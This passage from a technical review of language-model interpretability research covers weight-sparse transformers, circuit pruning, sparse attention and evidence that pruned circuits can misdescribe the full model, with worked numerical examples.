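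### Labels and causes

Selectivity doesn't show what a channel responds to, or whether the model needs it.

A label can be wrong even when a unit fires clearly. One of the feed-forward units with memory fires on "more" and "less", with average values of 0.55 to 0.64, and promotes the word "than". Its average value on "than" itself is only 0.05, so an analyst who decoded its output might mislabel it a "than" detector. Oskin found this by checking the unit on the words that label predicted. Listing the most active words isn't always enough either, because in the combined model such lists tended to fill up with frequent words like "the" until Oskin counted only the words on which a channel fired decisively.

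In the follow-up model, 78% of the feed-forward inputs were selective, but only 39% of the units had output that decoded into a recognisable category of words. Training a separate decoder for each layer raised this to 65%. Of the 72 heads in the later layers, 18 were clearly readable. The 78% needs some caution because the variance penalty used the same threshold of 0.003 as the definition of selectivity, and typical channels ended up only a little above it. Oskin notes that the count could change by tens of percentage points between checkpoints of the same run.

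The causal evidence comes mostly from feed-forward layers, since *Legible-by-Construction* reports no ablations of individual value channels. In the follow-up model, setting any one "A and B" unit to zero had almost no effect on the loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65. The most active pattern among these units also mattered little in the next-to-last layer, where restoring it alone after removing the units repaired only 3.7% of the damage. A concept that many units share can still matter. When Oskin removed the shared direction that separates function words from content words in the first fuzzy model, it did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

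Removing a few individual parts can change a model's prediction when researchers choose those parts by their effects. Oskin ranked feed-forward units and value channels by how much they contributed to a prediction. In models with sigmoids in both places, removing about four of the top contributors was typically enough to change the prediction, compared with 13 in an ordinary model. The ranking did not use selectivity or labels.

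The same paper also suggests that a unit can be readable without a range from 0 to 1. Oskin trained feed-forward layers with softplus, a function that has no upper limit but, like the sigmoid, always rises when its input rises. The weights of softplus units identified the words that activated them about as well as those of sigmoid units did. The weights of ordinary units, which use GELU, identified the strongest few inputs but did worse than chance on longer lists, because GELU sometimes falls when its input rises. Both new models kept the sigmoid on their attention values, so the result doesn't show whether heads need the range from 0 to 1.

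The midpoint causes another problem for heads, because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when nothing is driving it, so a value of 0.5 may not mean that a feature is half present. Oskin inserted a detector for a chosen token into a value channel and measured what the head collected. In the sigmoid model, the head collected 0.524 where the token was present and 0.485 where it was absent, compared with 0.38 and −0.06 in an ordinary model. Rescaling the inserted weights separated the two cases far better, so bounded heads can carry a clear signal. However, an analyst can learn little from a value without knowing what the channel outputs when nothing is driving it.

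### Naming the channel instead of its contents

The Prototype Transformer replaces attention heads with 32 shared channels in each layer. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, presented the design at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Each channel has a learned vector called a prototype. Every token is compared with all 32 prototypes, and a softmax divides the token among the channels. If $w_{jk}$ is the share of token $j$ that goes to channel $k$, the channel contains, at position $i$,

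$$m_{k,i} = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}\, V x_j}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}}$$

where $V$ works like a head's value matrix and $\beta_k$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that makes older tokens count for less. With $\beta_k = 0.5$, a token two positions back counts half as much as an equally relevant token one position back. The current token then reads a weighted mixture of the 32 channels, with weights that depend on its own similarity to the prototypes.

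A channel that mixes unrelated tokens blurs them into one average, which encourages each channel to specialise. Yordanov and colleagues report that some prototypes come to represent concepts people can name, such as "woman", and that changing selected prototypes alters specific behaviour but barely affects the model's general predictions. Compared with a count of selective channels, such edits are more direct evidence that a label matters.

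But the label identifies only the route that the content takes. We can know that a token wrote to the "woman" channel without knowing what $V x_j$ contains, because $V$ is as unrestricted as in an ordinary head. Oskin's design instead restricts the content and uses ordinary queries and keys to choose where to attend.

The shared channels also make it harder to retrieve a particular earlier token, since each channel provides only an average. In small models, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens worsened the Prototype Transformer's perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while that of an ordinary transformer in the style of Meta's LLaMA improved from 62.7 to 61.9. Doubling the Prototype Transformer's width removed most of the problem. In the largest comparison, its perplexity was 29.5, against 25.8 for the LLaMA-style model, although another language model rated the Prototype Transformer's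 writing samples higher. The design also needs less computation on long texts, because its computation grows in proportion to their length, while that of attention grows with the square of the length.

*Prototype Language Models* (2026) uses prototypes only at the output of an otherwise ordinary transformer. Each prediction activates a few prototypes, each of which adds its own contribution to the logits. Training keeps the prototypes close to the model's representations of training tokens, so an analyst can trace a prediction to similar training examples. The heads that produce the final vector still copy ordinary, unbounded values.

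## Do sparse connections give circuits small enough to understand?

In Oskin's models, each value channel can read from and write to all 768 numbers in the residual stream, so even a channel with a readable range depends on hundreds of weights. Gao and colleagues instead force most weights to zero, so that each part of the model connects to only a few others. On some simple tasks in Python code, they could trace the answer through a handful of connections. In one case, they used what they had found to predict mistakes that the model then made.

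### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues' models follow GPT-2's design with small changes, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because each step updates all the weights before the next selection. They start with every weight in use and gradually reduce how many they keep, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

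The limit covers almost everything, including the token embeddings. The exception is a table that adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token. This table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the values at each point where a component reads, computes or writes.

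Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. Reducing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

### Pruning a model down to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, it decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In others, it decides whether to open a file for reading or writing, based on the file's name, or whether a variable holds a set or a string.

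For each task, they look for the smallest circuit that still performs well. The parts of these circuits are much smaller than whole heads. A node is one neuron, one query, key or value channel of a head, or one number that a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one number and writes one number therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

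The pruning algorithm gives each node $i$ a mask with an adjustable number $\tau_i$ and keeps the node only if that number is positive. It adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + c \times (\text{number of nodes kept})$$

where $c$ sets the penalty for each extra node. The model's own weights stay fixed. Switching a node on or off is a sudden jump, which gradient descent can't handle, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place when it updates $\tau_i$. It then finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer, while guessing between two answers would give a loss of 0.69.

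Gao and colleagues freeze each node outside the circuit at its average value over the whole training distribution. This removes more information about the task than averaging over similar sentences, as Wang and colleagues did, so the circuit has to do more of the computation itself. But the algorithm also refits the scale and offset of the circuit's final logits, and Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this is justified in general.

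Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one (an ordinary model, with nearly all its weights nonzero) that predicted text equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. They measure size by the number of edges, which by definition favours sparse models to some extent. Their algorithm removes nodes, not edges, so if it keeps 10 neurons and 10 residual channels in a dense model, all 100 weights from those channels to those neurons count. In a sparse model, most of those weights would be zero and wouldn't count. Smaller circuits aren't necessarily ones people can understand, so Gao and colleagues also interpreted three of them by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these three because they looked simple.

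### Closing a string

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The first feed-forward layer uses two neurons. One detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and writes to residual channel 985. The other writes a positive number to channel 460 for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.

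A head in a later layer reads both. Its key channel 1 takes the quote detector, and its value channel 0 takes the quote type. The query is roughly the same at every position, so the head simply attends to wherever the detector is high. Write $d_j$ for the detector and $t_j$ for the type at position $j$, and let $c$ stand for the constant query and the usual scaling. The head's output is then

$$\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j(c\,d_j)\; t_j$$

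Suppose the attention score $c\,d_j$ is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets about 94% of the attention, so the value the head copies to the end of the text mostly reflects whether that mark is single or double. If the value is positive, the model predicts a closing double mark, and if it is negative, a closing single mark.

The key and the value each depend on a single residual channel. The attention score is one query number multiplied by one key number, whereas in an ordinary seventh-layer head it is the sum of 169 terms.

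Treating the query as constant is an approximation outside this task. When Gao and colleagues held the query constant across all the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. So the query's variation accounts for perhaps a sixth of its usefulness across ordinary code, even though this task doesn't need that variation.

The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this mechanism by following the weights, without any examples of the task. Some but not all of the nodes kept the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

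### Counting brackets and predicting a mistake

In another task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The circuit for this task is harder to follow, but it led to a more demanding test.

The embedding of an open bracket writes to three residual channels, which feed one value channel in the third attention layer. That head has almost no preference among positions, so it averages the value over all the tokens so far. If $b_j$ is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else, the result after $n$ tokens is proportional to

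$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j$$

The head writes this average to residual channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues call the list depth. A later head uses the list depth as a query. That head has an attention sink, an extra option in the softmax that absorbs attention and contributes no content. Nearly all the attention goes to the sink when the average is low, but when it is high enough, the head attends to the text and writes a signal to close two brackets.

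The average measures how densely open brackets occur, which isn't the same as how deeply the list is nested. Suppose a nested list has two open brackets in 10 tokens, an average of 0.2, and a flat list has one in 10, an average of 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens without another open bracket, its average also falls to 0.1, and the model should misclassify it as flat.

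Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete, unpruned model. As nested lists became longer, the model began to close them with only one bracket, and the errors followed the falling value of channel 1249. They also predicted that a code comment containing unmatched open brackets would raise the average and cause the opposite mistake, and such a comment did make the model close a flat list with two brackets.

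In these tests, the explanation correctly predicted failures on new kinds of input, which is stronger evidence than matching the model's answers on the original task. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This could mean that they average brackets in the same way, but long lists could also be hard for other reasons.

The diagram of this circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, leaves out parts that Gao and colleagues judged redundant. For example, the next attention layer writes a similar signal to channel 1249, so they removed its contribution and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. Replacing that layer's contribution with a scaled copy of the earlier signal raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, while removing it without compensating raised the loss by 0.004, so the two signals are similar but not identical. The six channels in the simplified circuit also have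 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head matches the name and copies the type forward. Gao and colleagues consider this circuit only partly interpretable.

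### Removing the circuit

A circuit that performs a task when everything else is averaged out is sufficient for the task, but the full model could still have another way to do it. Gao and colleagues therefore ran the reverse test, averaging out the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the rest of the model didn't contain a complete backup.

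This shows that the circuit includes something essential, but not that every node in it is essential or that the researchers have described each node correctly. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its value from randomly chosen text instead of its average, and it swaps the values of a relevant node between texts where that node supposedly means the same thing. Gao and colleagues found that even the first part was much harder to pass than the test with averages, and that their circuits passed the second part only for some tasks. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicates their main results but argues that the pruned circuits can differ from the model's own computation.

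### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit describes how a model does one task, but a weight in that circuit may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight does across the training distribution.

Dense models are probably hard to understand from their weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines the direct connections between tokens and outputs in a small one-layer model. The strongest connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is a side effect of passing many connections through a small residual stream, and it makes the model slightly worse. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so an analyst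 couldn't tell them apart by size.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. They show those places to a language model, with eight tokens of context on each side, and ask it for a short Python function that identifies them. For example, a function might return "true" for every token that is a number. They generate 100 candidate functions for each weight and score each one by switching the weight on and off according to its output.

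Let $L_0$ be the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight is active only where function $f$ is true. The function's recovery is

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

The inverse score is the same calculation with the weight active only where the function is false. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the increase is only 0.0001 when the weight is active just on numbers, recovery is 0.9. If the increase is 0.0009 when the weight is active everywhere except on numbers, the inverse score is 0.1. The overall score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse score, which is 0.9 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. A function that chose half the positions at random would score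 about 0.5.

Good scores on the text used to write the function could be luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also scored each function on new text. Their strictest measure averages the scores over ten new samples and requires the result to be reliably high. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
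| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two short-story models because they share an architecture and training data. On the strictest measure, the sparse one has about six times as many interpretable weights as the other. The Python model's higher score could be partly because code is so regular.

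Some of the published summaries are more favourable than the last column. The abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, in line with the single new sample. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of parameters in these sparse models have an explanation, but their count includes the weights that are zero. If 99% of the weights are zero, explaining 15% of the rest adds only 0.15 percentage points to the share of parameters explained.

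The method can reveal detail that a neuron's activity doesn't show. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. According to their descriptions, separate weights handle one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Another weight matters almost only at the words "import" and "from".

A low score may reflect the limits of the descriptions instead of the weight. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from predicting a closing mark too early. When the function describing this weight could use only the current token, its best score was −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. Letting the function look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. Most of the functions test only one token and can't easily express a condition such as "this refers to a person". The choice of language model also changed the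 percentages by up to about 30 points, but the order of the four transformers stayed the same.

These percentages come only from feed-forward weights, so they don't show whether individual query, key and value weights are equally readable. They also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. For example, the function for the "import" weight identifies the right places but doesn't explain how the weight changes the prediction there.

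### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this is because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits designed for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips couldn't close it, because fetching scattered weights takes extra wiring.

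They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed the scaling limit and the high cost as open problems in November 2026. Even with sparse weights, larger models might also use circuits too complicated to follow. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour to produce extremely large circuits at this level of detail, and people might need automated tools to interpret them.

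### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

One way to use a small sparse model is to link it to an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues did this with bridges, which are small learned maps placed before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse.

The sparse model and the bridges are trained together. Part of the training loss measures how accurately the bridges translate between the two streams. Another part comes from hybrid runs that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. The hybrid should make the same predictions as the dense model makes alone.

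To test the bridges, the researchers changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. In a four-layer model, they set a channel for quotation mark type to its single-quote value. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. In another test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to put a colon after `return True`, though the effect was smaller.

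The dense models therefore contain directions that respond to these edits as expected, but the dense model may not compute the quotation type in the same steps as the sparse model. The hybrid runs train the sparse model to match the dense model's outputs, which it might do with a different circuit. Gao and colleagues describe the bridge results as preliminary.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make an existing model's weights sparse without training a second model from scratch. They approximate each dense matrix as the product of two sparse ones:

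$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form one unit, which reads a few numbers and writes to a few others. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small and retrained the remaining weights, which gave a loss of 3.44. They also trained a model of the same size with sparse weights from the start, which reached 3.45. The replacement method needed 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training text, while training from the start needed 2.9 billion.

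Yan and colleagues also removed the circuits they had found. On two of four tasks, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit barely hurt performance or even improved it, unlike in Gao and colleagues' tests. However, only about 68% of that model's weights were zero, and Yan and colleagues chose nodes by estimated importance instead of learning masks. Gao and colleagues had found that choosing nodes by importance gives much larger circuits than learning masks. The result is a reason to repeat the removal test for each new model and pruning method, but it is weak evidence about models with 99.9% zeros.

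Deleting weights from a trained model may not simplify its computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned a vision transformer trained to classify images. The model's weights separated more clearly into groups, but the circuits for individual image classes were no smaller and shared just as many parts as before.

### Making attention sparse

Draye and colleagues leave the weights dense and restrict which positions exchange information. They give every possible attention connection a gate $G_{ij}$, which is either 0 or 1:

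$$\mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P(G_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

The gates apply after the softmax, so a head can close all its connections at a position and copy nothing. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the loss near a chosen target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above.

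This extra training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo, each on a single processor. Afterwards, each GPT-2 head had fewer than ten open connections on average in a 64-token text.

Task circuits also became smaller. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 to explain 90% of its preference for the right answer on one copying prompt, and 9 in the sparse version. Across several tasks and both models, sparse attention reduced the number of heads in these circuits by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 and the number of attention connections by a factor of 5.4 to 97. These factors can't be compared with the 16-fold reduction in Gao and colleagues' circuits, because that figure counts individual weights.

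The training partly changes how the model works. On two tasks, only 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after, so a circuit found in the sparse version doesn't reliably show how the original works. Draye and colleagues consider this expected, since they aim to reorganise the computation into something simpler.

### What each kind of sparsity reveals

Sparse attention shows which positions exchange information in a particular text. But each open connection can still carry all of a head's value channels, and dense matrices still determine the query and key. If a model with sparse attention closed a string correctly, an analyst might see a single connection from the end of the text to the opening quotation mark, but she would still have to work out that it carried the type of mark and why the head attended to that position.

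Draye and colleagues studied the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five connections carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original model. To find out what had shaped the queries and keys, they needed another tool, a separately trained network that describes feed-forward outputs as sums of features. Features for "opposite" and "large" had driven the keys.

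Sparse weights show which channels an attention head uses, but they don't limit how many positions it attends to. In the string-closing circuit, the weights show which channel supplies the key and which supplies the value, and these channels are the same for every text. The bracket-counting circuit, however, sends one value channel through a head that averages over the entire text, so almost every position contributes to the result.

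Draye and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of sparsity. This might make the model easier to read, but it could also rule out some simple mechanisms. The bracket counter, for example, needs very few weights but a very large number of attention connections, so penalizing those connections would push the model towards a different way of counting.

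## When does a small, readable circuit misdescribe the model it came from?

Pruning a model leaves its remaining weights unchanged, but the smaller model can reach the right answer in a way that the full model doesn't. In February 2026, Drori published evidence on the forum LessWrong that this happens to circuits from weight-sparse transformers. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, which came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeats the main experiment of Gao and colleagues and then compares the pruned circuits with the full models.

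### Repeating the experiment on short stories

Drori trained two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short stories. One model was dense, with 1.4 million weights. The other three were wider but sparse, with between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. The three tasks were in ordinary English instead of code:

| Task | Example | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | when leo ran to the beach, | he |
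| Two names | when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her |
| Questions | why do you want that key | ? |

In the two-name task, the pronoun has to match the first name. The task simplifies the sentences about Mary and John that Wang and colleagues used with GPT-2 small.

At the same task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues had counted edges, which favours sparse models by definition, so the replication addresses one objection to their result. But the models did not have equal numbers of nonzero weights.

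Drori also changed the pruning method. Gao and colleagues had set pruned nodes to their average values, but Drori found that setting them to zero usually gave much smaller circuits and used zero from then on. One commenter was surprised because they had generally found the opposite. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Because the methods differ, it is uncertain how far the problems below affect Gao and colleagues' circuits.

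The small circuits describe the pruned model, and the full model can behave differently. The circuits looked easy to understand. In the one for the two-name task, a head attends mostly to the start of the text, where the first name is. Its value nodes respond to male or female names, and its output lowers the score of "him" when the first name is female.

### A task the model never learned

Drori first tried pruning for a nonsensical task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. For example, "when rita went to the woods," had to continue with another "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes reached a loss below 0.05, meaning it typically gave the required word a probability above 95%. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

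Part of this circuit may be real, since the model has to represent the gender of a name to choose between "he" and "she". But it would not learn from the stories to connect gender with "is" and "when". Pruning can produce such a connection because there are so many possible circuits. Even among 1,000 nodes, there are about $2 \times 10^{57}$ ways to choose 30. Earlier work on image tasks found that similar masks can perform well even in networks with random weights.

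The nonsense task shows that a low loss with 30 nodes is weak evidence that the model contains the mechanism. The smaller circuit for the real task is slightly better evidence. The nonsense task doesn't show that any particular circuit is false. One commenter fairly objected that the shape of a real screw is still informative even though someone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw.

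### The same parts with different behaviour

The pronoun circuit uses a single head in the second layer. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so every position gets the same score and the head attends to all of them equally.

The circuit still gives the right answer because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Suppose the text has seven tokens, and a value node is 1 at the name and 0 elsewhere. A head that gives the name 90% of its attention copies 0.9, while one that attends equally to all seven tokens copies 1/7, or about 0.14. The signal is weaker but still favors the right pronoun.

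Drori argues that the full model couldn't have worked this way. Its head has other value nodes, so attending everywhere would presumably mix in whatever they carry from the other words. An analyst who had only the pruned circuit would conclude that the head doesn't choose where to attend, and so would make wrong predictions. If the text mentioned a boy and a girl, for example, the pruned head would average the two and might cancel them out, while the full head could still pick one.

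Replacing pruned nodes with their averages instead of zeros wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If pruning replaces every query and key node in a head with a constant, each position again gets the same attention score, unless the model adds information about position inside the head.

Individual nodes also changed their behaviour. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
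|---|---|---|
| 1651, first layer, two-name task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| 244, attention output in the second layer, two-name task | Shows the gender of the first name | Does not depend on the first name at the final token |
| 1455, feed-forward output in the second layer, question task | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Does not show whether the sentence was a question |

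Node 1651 changes fairly little. Its value is higher for male names than for female names in both models, so a later node could use it in much the same way. The other two nodes carry information in the pruned model that they lack in the full one, at least at the position where the prediction depends on it. A node's value depends on everything that feeds into it. Pruning removes most of those inputs, so keeping a node's weights doesn't preserve what it computes.

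Researchers could catch this kind of error with little extra work by also plotting each node's values in the full model. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting account is better supported because they tested its predictions on the unpruned model.

### Two rules that agree until the test

In the two-name task, Drori pruned only on sentences where the two names had opposite genders. Two rules give the right answer on all of these sentences: use the gender of the first name, or use the opposite of the second name's gender. For "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", both rules give "him". If Alex replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her".

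The full model had a residual stream of 3,072 numbers. On sentences where both names had the same gender, it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, counting only "him" and "her". On opposite-gender sentences, it was right 89% of the time. Drori pruned the model 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, as the second rule would.

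Drori concludes that the full model must have been using the first rule. It probably relied mostly on that rule, but could also have used the second a little. The two rules would then support each other on opposite-gender sentences and conflict on same-gender ones, which would fit the drop from 0.89 to 0.81. If so, pruning kept a minor mechanism the model already had and discarded the main one, and the circuit would be just as misleading about the model.

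Runs with identical settings could also produce circuits that followed different rules depending on the random seed, so a single pruning run can't establish how the model works. The 77 successes are not entirely independent evidence, because Drori tuned the settings once for this model and task and used them for every run. Different settings might have produced fewer bad circuits.

### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

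Removing most of a model also removes most of what it writes to the residual stream. Drori found that the stream was smaller in the pruned model just before the final layer normalisation. Normalisation divides by the size of the stream, so it enlarges what is left.

Suppose the stream holds four numbers, and normalisation divides each by their root mean square (the square root of the average of their squares). The right pronoun's logit exceeds the wrong one's by three times the normalised first number. In the full model, ten nodes each write 0.1 to the first number, and other nodes write a total of 3 to each of the remaining numbers, so the stream is (1, 3, 3, 3). In a circuit that keeps one of the ten nodes and removes all the other nodes, the stream is (0.1, 0, 0, 0).

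| Model | First number | Divisor | Normalised value | Probability of the right pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | 2.65 | 0.38 | 76% |
| Pruned | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 99.8% |
| Pruned, with the full model's divisor | 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.04 | 53% |

The circuit keeps a tenth of the signal but is far more confident than the full model. With the normalisation divisor fixed, the same circuit does little better than guessing. Normalisation could also compensate for the pronoun circuit's uniform attention, since a signal of 0.14 instead of 0.9 matters less if it is enlarged afterwards.

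Drori tested this by recording the divisors during a run of the full model and using them in the pruned one. With the divisors frozen this way, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as the explanation predicts. On the two-name task, freezing made circuits from the model with 3,072 numbers in its stream do better on same-gender sentences, but it made circuits from a model with 1,024 do worse. The tuning of the pruning settings may explain some of this difference. Drori still thinks freezing is right in principle, but it evidently doesn't solve the whole problem.

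### Why removing the circuit doesn't settle the question

The tests so far concern whether a circuit is sufficient. Gao and colleagues had also tested whether their circuits were necessary, by removing them from the full model, and performance collapsed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* puts both tests on one scale. Let $m(S)$ be the average performance when only the nodes in the set $S$ work normally and the rest are fixed at their averages. With $M$ for the whole model and $\varnothing$ for no nodes at all, the share of performance that $S$ retains is

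$$r(S) = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as the share of the model's behavior that a circuit retains, and completeness as the share that the rest of the model retains without the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

The removal test can show that the full model hardly needs a circuit, even if that circuit works alone. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that other components may compensate for the circuit's loss.

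But a circuit could pass both tests and still misdescribe the model. The pronoun circuit's value nodes, combined with uniform attention, are sufficient for the task. Removing them from the full model would probably ruin its performance too, because its head appears to copy the name's gender through them. Neither result would show that the full model attends selectively.

The tests can also miss important nodes because each test removes a whole group at once. Suppose three nodes contribute to the score for the right answer, and the model gets it right when the total is positive. Node A contributes 2, B contributes 5 and C contributes −5, so the full model's total is 2. A circuit containing only A also scores 2, and removing A from the model leaves 0, so the circuit passes both tests perfectly. But removing only B changes the total to −3 and makes the answer wrong. The circuit leaves out B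 and C, even though they matter, because their contributions cancel.

Gao and colleagues considered whether averaging out nodes might make their circuits look better than they were. They argued that putting a model into an unusual state should hurt its performance much more often than help it. That may be true of a randomly chosen set of nodes, but pruning searches for the sets with the lowest loss, so it can find the exceptions.

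As a further test, Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rises when each is removed alone. All the circuits Drori checked were missing many of the top 20 or so. The missing nodes often had no recognisable meaning and were active on most tokens, and Drori suspects they mainly keep the model's internal values in their normal range. If so, an explanation could reasonably leave them out, so Drori doesn't regard this test as a good measure of faithfulness.

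The choice of ablation can also change how faithful a circuit from an ordinary transformer appears. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways ablation experiments vary and re-examines three published circuits. Two of them, including the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, were much less faithful than reported when tested more precisely.

### Random and worst-case removal

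A commenter on Drori's post who works on splitting up models' weights had seen similar problems and suggested a stricter test. Researchers choose the nodes to keep, and an adversary then chooses which of the others to remove to make the loss as high as possible. In the example above, the adversary would remove B and leave C, which would show that A is only part of the explanation. The commenter expects this test would also remove the need to freeze the normalisation.

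A milder version removes the other nodes at random. If B and C were each multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, the answer would be wrong only 18% of the time. Random removal is easier to carry out, but contributions that cancel will often still roughly cancel.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, show how much the choice can matter. They split the weight matrices of a dense model with 67 million parameters into thousands of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. For a given prediction, pruning assigns each piece $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. In the strict test, an adversary can multiply the piece by any number $m_c$ in the range

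$$g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and it uses gradient ascent to find the combination that does the most damage. Ordinary pruning checks only the single case where every $m_c$ equals $g_c$.

After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. After "The prince lost", it gives "his" 0.512. The table shows how circuits for these predictions performed under the three kinds of removal:

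| Circuit | Ordinary | Random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her", 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", 160 pieces | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to read. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, and another detects that a pronoun is likely after "lost". The circuit also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". But the worst-case test shows that other pieces can completely overturn the prediction, so they must matter too. Removing pieces at random did not reveal this. A better warning was that the six pieces gave "her" a higher probability than the full model did. Braun and colleagues explain that the small circuit leaves out paths that favour other words, so it has no competing predictions to suppress.

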